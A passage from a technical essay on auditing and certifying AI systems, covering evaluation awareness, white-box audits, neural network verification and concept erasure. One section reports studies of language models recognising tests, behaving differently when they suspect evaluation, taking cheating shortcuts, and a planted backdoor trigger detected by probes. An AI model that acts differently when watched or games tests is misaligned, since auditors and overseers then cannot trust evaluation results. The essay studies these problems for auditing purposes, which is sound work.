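Demir and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the problem, all of which slowed the growth of bias without preventing it. One method trained the model to give similar probabilities for the next word under both prompts in a pair. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, but it inserted unnecessary demographic phrases into longer answers. The researchers therefore call forced-choice benchmarks "insufficient certifiers of invariance". They used only one small model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models. Still, a certifier who tested this model before its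 helpfulness training would have misjudged the model that training produced.

Testers can reduce these problems by varying the conditions more and recording them. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) argue that a fairness test should specify the purpose of the prompt, the conversation before it, the model's settings and the score needed to pass. Their method found up to 60% more violations than an earlier one that checks whether answers stay consistent when the tester swaps genders or synonyms. So a model that looks fair under one test design can look unfair under another. A certifier can learn from a good record which conditions a result covers, but not how the model behaves outside them.

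A model can also perform differently in use than on a test because the test was in its training data. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score on it.

### Systems that respond to being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose a model recognises a share d of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate q whenever it doesn't recognise a test. Its failure rate during testing is (1 − d)·q, so n clean tests show only that q is at most about 3/(n(1 − d)). If d is 0.9, 3,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1% in ordinary use, ten times the 0.1% limit that would apply if the model recognised no tests. If d is 1, they are compatible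 with any rate. Even the corrected bound is too optimistic if the tests that are easiest to recognise are also the most likely to elicit misbehaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation was an evaluation. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

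These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues also point out that the question may influence the answer, that a model might answer dishonestly, and that their public transcripts may not resemble any company's real traffic.

Developers report more direct evidence in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, in a passage that thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes. Anthropic reports a rate for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares with those of earlier models:

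| Model | Share of audit transcripts with evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

To get these figures, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts if it scores at least 6, meaning the internal evidence links the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the other safety results.

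Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, often doesn't appear in the model's text. Anthropic described it in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that the model's activations suggested awareness but its text did not in 6.5% of conversation turns. Both suggested awareness in only 0.3% of turns, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the cases.

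Models can learn to think about tests without being trained specifically to do so. OpenAI found that as o3 and newer models were trained to improve their capabilities, they reasoned more about how they would be graded or monitored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, their account of the same research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

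The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour varies a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two of Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. Anthropic thought that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports other research which also suggests that reasoning models act much the same when they say they are in a test.

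Tests can even make a model look worse than it is. Infobae reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but they followed the warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

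Success depended on what the models thought the test was for. In runs where the model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, but the study suggests that an auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

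More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can detect even simulations based on real conversations through inconsistencies in the simulated responses of software tools. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator has already declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

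### What access to the weights adds

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only give the system inputs and look at its outputs. A white-box audit also lets the auditor read and change the weights and activations.

One advantage of having the weights is that an auditor can use them to decide where to search. In the two-neuron hiring network, the auditor can work out from the weights that the group matters only when x is above 0.99, and go on to test those applicants first. No one can work this out by inspection in a large network, but the auditor can still use the weights to calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and then keep changing the input in the direction that leads towards a failure. An auditor who sees only outputs has to find that direction by trial and error.

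White-box access can also reveal differences that haven't yet affected the output. Later researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of the model from the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024 to detect whether the trigger was active. According to Barez and colleagues, these classifiers ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. The classifiers did not fix the problem, and deception that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

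Access to a model's internals helps auditors deal with evaluation awareness mainly by letting them intervene on it. In an experiment that would be impossible with access to outputs alone, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of test awareness, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model may be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in real use than the tests suggest.

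Anthropic also mentions another interpretation of the result. Noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do the same with real requests. In that case, suppressing the awareness removes a normal safeguard. The intervention was also incomplete, since it had less effect on unexpressed awareness than on what the model said about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew the right answer because they had created the difference themselves, but an auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't know it.

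Outside auditors often can't examine a model's internals, because developers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to work without internal access for this reason, although they think the limits of asking a model about tests are the strongest argument for white-box methods. If a model recognises tests, an outside body assessing the system under the EU AI Act has a good argument that other means have proved insufficient and that it needs access to the parameters.

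An audit with white-box access still doesn't provide a guarantee. Anthropic's figure of 43% comes from a sample of transcripts and depends on a judge's reading of the internal evidence. If an auditor reads the activations for 3,000 inputs and finds nothing wrong, the 3/n bound applies, because the auditor has examined only those inputs. To rule out failures on untested inputs, the auditor has to derive a conclusion about all of them from the weights.

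## Proofs about behaviour computed from the weights

Neural network verification is the task of proving claims about whole sets of inputs at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the standard query as

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Here Φ is the network, X is a set of inputs and S is the set of outputs that the specification forbids. In the two-neuron hiring network,

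score = ReLU(x) − 50·ReLU(x + a − 1.99)

Let X contain every applicant in group 1 (a = 1) with x between 0 and 1, and let S be the negative scores. The verifier has to prove that none of these applicants gets a negative score. This holds because the score equals x up to x = 0.99 and then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. The verifier isn't given this description of the score and has to derive enough of it from the weights to complete the proof.

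### Intervals, straight lines and cases

The simplest method calculates a range for each number in the network, one layer at a time. With x between 0 and 1, h1 lies in [0, 1]. The input to the second ReLU is x − 0.99, which lies in [−0.99, 0.01], so h2 lies in [0, 0.01]. The score therefore lies between 0 − 50·0.01 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The lower bound of −0.5 combines the lowest h1, at x = 0, with the highest h2, at x = 1, and no applicant has both.

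Linear relaxation avoids this by keeping track of how each number depends on x. If the input z to a ReLU can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. For h2, with l = −0.99 and u = 0.01, the upper line is 0.01x. The score is therefore at least x − 50·0.01x = 0.5x, which is never negative, and this proves the claim. The lower line gives an upper bound on the score. With α = 0.02, that bound is x − (x − 0.99) = 0.99, the exact maximum. A badly chosen α would give a weaker bound, so α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. This verifier won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026.

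Branch and bound splits a question into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. We couldn't prove with intervals alone that scores are never negative, but we can after one split on h2. If h2 is off, the score is h1, which is at least 0. If h2 is on, x is at least 0.99, so h1 is too, and the score is at least 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49.

When a claim is false, splitting the range helps find a counterexample. Suppose the employer claims that the gap within a matched pair never exceeds 0.3. The gap is zero up to x = 0.99. The verifier splits the remaining range at 0.995 and finds that the gap in the lower half is at most 0.25. The gap in the upper half is between 0.25 and 0.5, so the verifier tries x = 1, gets a gap of 0.5 and refutes the claim.

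A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can make them complete for ReLU networks, because fixing every ReLU as on or off leaves only linear formulas, which a computer can check exactly.

### Fairness queries compare two copies of one network

A verifier might check the matched pairs in the hiring network by bounding each group's scores and subtracting. Interval bounds put group 0 in [0, 1] and group 1 in [−0.5, 1], so score(x, 0) − score(x, 1) lies in [−1, 1.5], although its true range is [0, 0.5].

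Tighter bounds for each group barely help. The exact ranges are [0, 1] and [0, 0.99], and subtracting the second from the first still gives [−0.99, 1]. The upper end of this range compares the best applicant in group 0 with the worst in group 1, but the two people in a matched pair have the same x.

Because h1 is the same for both applicants, it cancels out when the verifier bounds the difference directly. The applicant in group 0 has an h2 of zero, so the difference is 50 times the h2 of the applicant in group 1. Even plain intervals give the exact range of this difference, [0, 0.5].

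A fairness verifier therefore has to analyse two copies of the network together, with most of their inputs shared. This doubles the number of ReLUs, so if the network has 300, the two copies have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of on and off instead of 2³⁰⁰.

A verifier can track shared inputs with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points Gε + c, where c is a centre, the columns of G are directions of movement, and each entry of ε ranges from −1 to 1. If the verifier writes x as 0.5 + 0.5ε with the same ε for both copies of the hiring network, the shared part cancels when it subtracts one score from the other.

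Until 2026, the standard file format for verification queries could not express a comparison like this, so researchers had to build the comparison into one larger network, as Khedr and Shoukry did for CertiFair. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the format, released that year, that allows queries about several networks or several runs of the same one.

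### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For the condition "p or q or not r", where each leter is 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron for each condition in the puzzle, and others that detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. Some input makes all of these neurons output 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could settle every query quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.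 This result concerns the worst case, and many queries about real networks are much easier.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear parts of the network, even if some ReLUs have the wrong outputs, and then repairs those ReLUs one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if that ReLU keeps needing repair.

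Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 queries about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved the property in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. This doesn't mean that 94% of the claims were true, because 1,182 of the answers were counterexamples. The following results for α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues report, show how much the outcome depends on the network and the question:

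| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generators of road images, each with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
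| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Convolutional image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The road-image networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier can divide the input space into small boxes. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are much smaller, yet a fifth of the queries about them remained unresolved because every pixel can change.

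SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, helps to show the value of branch and bound. It searched for counterexamples and used linear relaxation but did not split cases. It refuted 1,007 claims, almost as many as the winner's 1,182, but proved only 544, compared with the winner's 1,982. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers of some benchmarks had removed the queries that simple bounds could settle.

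The competition includes transformers only in reduced form. The two image transformers in one benchmark have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another benchmark, safeNLP, uses an existing language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier analyses only a small classifier, with 128 hidden neurons, that reads those numbers and decides, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a machine. A proof about this classifier does not establish how a chatbot would answer.

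### Proofs of fairness for tabular data

Urban and colleagues wanted to verify fairness for every possible applicant, a goal they described in 2019 as "still a long way from being practical". The earlier work they cite with equally definite guarantees, which covered other fairness criteria, could handle only two hidden neurons.

Their tool, LIBRA, first divides the input space into boxes along the features that are not sensitive. It keeps dividing a box until only one decision is possible in it, or until at most U of the network's ReLUs could switch between on and off within it. If a box reaches a minimum width L before that, LIBRA sets it aside. For each remaining box that allows more than one decision, it works backwards from the decisions to the inputs that lead to them. It then ignores the sensitive feature and checks whether the regions for "approve" and "deny" overlap. An overlap means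 that two people who differ only in the sensitive feature get different decisions.

In their small credit-approval example, the inputs are loan size and age, both scaled from 0 to 1. The network has four hidden neurons, which gives 16 combinations of on and off. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, LIBRA proves that age makes no difference for loans up to 0.5 and finds that it does matter between 0.54 and 0.75. It sets aside loans above 0.75 without a result. Urban and colleagues call this "pay-as-you-go certification" because an auditor with more computing time can raise U or lower L and return to the boxes that were set aside.

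This output is more useful than a yes or no because it tells the employer or lender which applicants the bias affects. The auditor can also check one part of the population, such as whether the network discriminates by gender among Hispanic people over 45. If the network doesn't receive age as an input but might infer it from the ZIP code, the auditor can treat the ZIP code as sensitive instead.

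Later tools tried to make such proofs feasible for larger networks. According to *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), DeepGemini translates the fairness requirement into formulas for a general-purpose logic solver, which limits how large a network it can handle. Fairify is more efficient because it breaks the problem into smaller ones and removes neurons.

*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports a verification run that refuted individual fairness for 19 networks, was inconclusive for 6 and proved it for none. The paper distinguishes global individual fairness, which covers the whole input space, from local individual fairness, which often covers only the regions around given inputs. A single matched pair is enough to refute a global claim, even if its ages, jobs and incomes would never occur together, so a refutation doesn't show that the network treats many real people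 unfairly.

An auditor can respond by excluding impossible applicants from the range, if someone can specify them. The auditor can also report the share of the input space that is biased, as Urban and colleagues do. Both *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* and *Correct-By-Construction* try to change the network so that a proof succeeds, the first through repair and the second through training.

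### Certificates for small language models

Trying every possible replacement for the words in a text quickly becomes impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) replace this set of texts with a continuous region that a verifier can handle.

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen and colleagues trained the embeddings from scratch so that pairs such as "man" and "woman" ended up close together, then kept them fixed while training the rest of the model. To verify a sentence, they let every number in every word's embedding vary by up to ε and used zonotopes to bound the model's output. They used binary search to find the largest ε for which they could prove that the prediction stayed the same. They certified the sentence if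 this ε was at least δ, the greatest distance between a gendered word and its gender-related neighbours. Every combination of replacements within that distance then gives the same prediction.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used records from the 1994 US census, rewritten as sentences, and had the models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They selected 50 sentences, half from each income class, and treated the 50 words closest to "male" and the 50 closest to "female" as gender-related. The resulting δ was 0.0003.

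| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Income prediction | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Detection of toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The two income models are equally accurate, but the proofs succeeded for 45 of the 50 sentences on the eight-block model and only 6 on the ten-block model. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger model is less fair or just harder to verify. They count it as unfair either way, which is sensible for a certifier but makes the score a poor measure of bias.

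The sample is small, and the paper describes its 50 sentences both as held-out data and as a selection from the training set. The method also depends heavily on the embeddings. If "male" and "female" had identical embeddings, δ for that pair would be zero and the certificate would be automatic, because the model would receive the same input for either word. The certificate covers swaps between words with nearby embeddings in a fixed sentence, so it doesn't cover a change of first name or college unless those embeddings are also close. Signals of this kind affected decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments with résumés. The models only choose between two labels, so the proof doesn't have to deal with the meaning of a written answer.

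### Bounds that loosen with depth

Errors in the bounds can accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose two numbers p and q both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = p + q and t = p − q, and the next computes (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2, which are p and q again. Interval bounds put s and t in [−2, 2], and therefore put the final numbers in [−2, 2] too, which is twice their true range. Repeating this pair of layers ten times, for 20 layers in total, makes the computed range 1,024 times too wide.

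Linear relaxation would get this example exactly right because it keeps p and q in the formulas. But every ReLU that could be either on or off adds some slack, and a deep network has many of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verifiers to what a component does inside the network instead of to the final output. In its experiments on single attention layers, CROWN, a linear-relaxation method, did better than intervals on small models but worse on the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2. A method that does better on a small network may therefore be the wrong choice for a large one.

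Branching can remove the slack if there is enough time. Training networks so that the bounds stay tight also helps, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. The competition's organisers describe six image classifiers trained this way. With up to 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 queries, about 5% overall and 14% for one of the networks.

### Neighbourhoods that contain few real inputs

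Most proofs about images cover only tiny changes to a particular picture. One benchmark in the competition concerns whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even thousands of such proofs would cover almost none of the pictures the robot will take.

Researchers have proved claims about small networks over much larger ranges of inputs. The control-system queries in the competition cover every state within fixed limits, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12. This approach works because the networks have at most six inputs.

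For images, a second network, called a generator, can describe realistic variation. It takes a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, and produces a picture. The verifier analyses the generator together with the network that reads the picture, and proves a claim about every picture the generator can produce from those numbers. This covers changes people care about, but the proof applies to the real road only if the generator's pictures resemble what a camera would record.

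For language, safeNLP uses the smallest box that contains the numerical representations of a sentence and its automatically generated paraphrases. The box covers far more than the original sentence, but a user may still write a paraphrase that falls outside it. Many points inside the box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be an input that nobody could type.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why covering all texts up to a certain length is not a practical alternative to choosing a range. In the worst case, a verifier that only looks at outputs would have to try a number of texts that grows exponentially with the length. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a range with a compact description, such as a set of rules that generates exactly the texts in that range. A certifier could write such rules for an application form, but it is hard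 to imagine rules that describe everything people might type into a chatbot.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Many verifiers model a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose the employer's computer keeps three significant digits after each step, and an applicant in group 1 has x = 0.996. The exact gap is 50·0.006 = 0.3. The computer rounds x + a = 1.996 to 2.00, so it gets 0.01 for h2 and a gap of 0.5. A proof that the gap never exceeds 0.3 up to x = 0.996 would be correct for exact arithmetic, but the bound would not hold for the hiring system the employer runs.

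Real systems usually keep more digits, so the error at each step is much smaller. But a large network performs millions of steps, and someone looking for a failure can focus on inputs close to the limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another.

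The next year's organisers responded by rerunning every counterexample, using the same software for all of them. If the output missed the specification's limit by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but the counterexample no longer counted as evidence against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't establish the right answer in borderline cases.

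Some verifiers account for rounding error in their proofs. PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. An auditor can also leave a margin, for example by proving a limit of 0.29 when the specification allows 0.3. To know that the margin is large enough, the auditor needs a bound on the rounding error for the hardware and software the employer will use.

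Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winner had one wrong answer or missing counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The second-placed verifier, vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI programming assistant. To catch false proofs, the competition's organisers include networks built from logic puzzles with known solutions, and others with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find.

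A certifier would rather not trust any of these programs. Some researchers have built verifiers that output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. A checked proof would remove doubts about the verifier's code, but the rounding problem would remain if the proof assumed exact arithmetic.

### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

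A proof about a network's behaviour applies to all networks that compute the same function, even if their internals differ. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen use this fact to make harder benchmarks. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but more of its ReLUs can be either on or off. The rewritten network satisfies the same specifications, but proving them takes more work.

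The difference can matter to an employer too. Suppose someone adds two neurons to the hiring network, both computing ReLU(x + a), with output weights of 7 and −7. Their contributions cancel, so no score changes and every proof about the scores still holds. But if later training moves the first weight from 7 to 7.1, everyone in group 1 gains 0.1 relative to the matching applicant in group 0. The original network had no such neurons, so the same training could not have had this effect on it.

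Verifiers can partly deal with this by proving that a property still holds after small changes to the weights. The latest version of NNV, another tool from the competition, can analyse such changes. If the allowed changes were large enough, the proof would fail for the network with the extra neurons, but the auditor would still have to work out why. LIBRA has a similar limitation, because it can identify the loans for which age matters but not the computation responsible. A complete verifier's list of cases may contain thousands of combinations of on and off neurons, which no one can read as an explanation.

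## Removing a social attribute from internal representations

Concept erasure edits one of a network's representations so that a chosen attribute can no longer be read from it, whereas a verifier proves a claim about the outputs of an unmodified network. If a layer holds no information about an applicant's group, anything the later layers compute from it has the same distribution in both groups, however complicated those layers are. In that case, an auditor would not need to analyze the later layers. The main difficulty is showing that the information has been removed and not just made harder to find.

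### Equal averages and linear guardedness

A representation guards an attribute against a class of predictors if no predictor in the class can predict the attribute from the representation better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) establishes exactly when this holds for linear predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a coefficient and add up the products and a constant. The simplest probes that auditors train on activations, such as logistic regressions, are linear in this sense.

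"Better" here means a lower average loss under any loss function that is convex in the prediction. A loss function is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

Let X be the representation and let A be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. The theorem states that X linearly guards A exactly when every feature has zero covariance with A:

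Cov(Xᵢ, A) = P(A = 1) · (E[Xᵢ | A = 1] − E[Xᵢ]) = 0

The right-hand side shows that this is the same as requiring both groups to have the same average representation.

Equal averages are enough because they make a constant guess at least as good as any linear predictor. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot raise the average loss, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction is the prediction for its average representation, which is the same for both groups. The replacement therefore gives everyone the same prediction.

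Equal averages are also necessary. With cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess is the share of people in group 1. Giving feature Xᵢ a small coefficient w changes the loss at an initial rate of −Cov(Xᵢ, A) per unit of w. Unless the covariance is zero, some small coefficient lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

An auditor can therefore check for linear guardedness by comparing two averages, without training a single probe.

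### The smallest edit that works

Suppose we edit the representation with an affine function r(x) = Px + b. The new covariance with the attribute is P·Cov(X, A), so the edit works exactly when the matrix P sends the vector Cov(X, A) to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. The LEACE eraser is the one that moves the representation least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new:

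r(x) = x − W⁺ P_{WΣ_XA} W (x − E[X])

Σ_XA contains the covariances between the features and the attribute. The matrix W "whitens" the features, making them uncorrelated and giving them equal variance, and W⁺ reverses this. P_{WΣ_XA} keeps only the part of the whitened features along the attribute's direction. The eraser converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the features.

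When there are two groups and the features' covariance matrix Σ has an inverse, we can write c for Σ_XA and simplify the formula to

r(x) = x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

As an example, take two features with mean zero, covariance matrix Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and covariances c = (1, 0) with the attribute. Then cᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 2/3, so the eraser subtracts x1 − x2/2 from the first feature and leaves the second alone:

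r(x1, x2) = (x2/2, x2)

Both new features are multiples of x2, which had zero covariance with the attribute, so both covariances are now zero.

Setting x1 to zero would also remove the attribute, but it would change the representation more. The average squared change would be the variance of x1, which is 2. For LEACE it is the average of (x1 − x2/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The value x2/2 is the best linear prediction of x1 from x2, so the eraser keeps the part of x1 that can be linearly predicted from x2. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same eraser is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so it would still be the best choice if we counted changes to x1 ten times as heavily as changes to x2.

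The edit is small in practice too. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the direction it uses, removed 360 and still left some of the information behind.

Belrose and colleagues also tested the eraser on short biographies of people in 28 professions. They erased gender from BERT's representations and used logistic regression to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the difference between genders in how often the classifier correctly identified people in a given profession. After erasure, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting therefore undid most of the reduction in bias, even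 though gender was still linearly guarded.

### What one nonlinear step can recover

Suppose a feature x is +1 or −1 equally often in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. Its average is zero in both groups, so it linearly guards the group, and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But its absolute value is 1 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. Two neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the next layer of an ordinary network could identify everyone's group.

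A simple cutoff can do harm as well. If an employer uses x as the score and hires everyone above 0.5, half of group 0 is hired and nobody in group 1 is. The theorem guarantees equal average scores, not equal shares of people above a cutoff. With groups of equal size, the employer could also guess "group 0" whenever x is above 0.5 and "group 1" otherwise, and be right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. A logistic regression trained to predict group from x would give everyone the same probability, so an auditor who relied on one would find no sign that x reveals group membership.

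A choice among three options can reveal even more. Suppose the employer offers three jobs, scores each applicant x for the first, −x for the second and 0.5 for the third, and assigns everyone to the job with their highest score. The third job then goes to everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, although every score is a linear function of a guarded feature. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) proves that a softmax classifier, which turns several linear scores into probabilities, can separate the groups in this way when it has more than two classes, even if the representation guards a two-valued attribute against logistic regression. The biography classifier chose among 28 professions, so it could have leaked the attribute in this way.

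Belrose and colleagues tried to protect a whole network by erasing the concept from every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit to one layer changes what the next layer receives, so they fitted the erasers in order, starting from the first layer. When they erased part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69. The model clearly relied on the linear information, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a layer also stores a concept in a nonlinear form. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under constant scrubbing would learn to store concepts nonlinearly.

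### Erasure against every predictor

An attribute is guarded against all predictors only if the edited representation X′ is statistically independent of it, which means that the whole distribution of X′, and not only its average, must be the same in both groups. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that achieving this without destroying useful content is intractable unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation might contain the group in encrypted form, and nobody could feasibly find the information to remove it.

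Even an ideal eraser loses something. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound that holds whenever X′ is independent of A:

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the edited representation keeps about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once we know the person's group. The bound holds because X′ contains no information about the group, so it can only help to distinguish people within a group.

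If the groups are of equal size, the feature x from the previous example carries 1.5 bits, since it is 0 half the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each. The group accounts for 1 of those bits, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 0.5. An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input keeps nothing, because it has to map +1, −1 and 0 to a single value to make the groups alike. An eraser that replaces each 0 with +1 or −1 at random keeps the full 0.5 bits. It makes the groups look the same and preserves the signs in group 0, but the signs in group 1 carry no information about the applicants. An employer who hired the applicants with +1 would hire half of each group, but would be choosing the members of group 1 at random.

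The bound assumes that representations can take only finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one group, so the original representation always reveals the group. This example satisfies both assumptions, but real data may not. The paper also considers partial erasure, where keeping u bits of information means leaking at least u − H(X | A) bits about the attribute. In its controlled tests, earlier methods either leaked a lot about the attribute or destroyed all the useful information.

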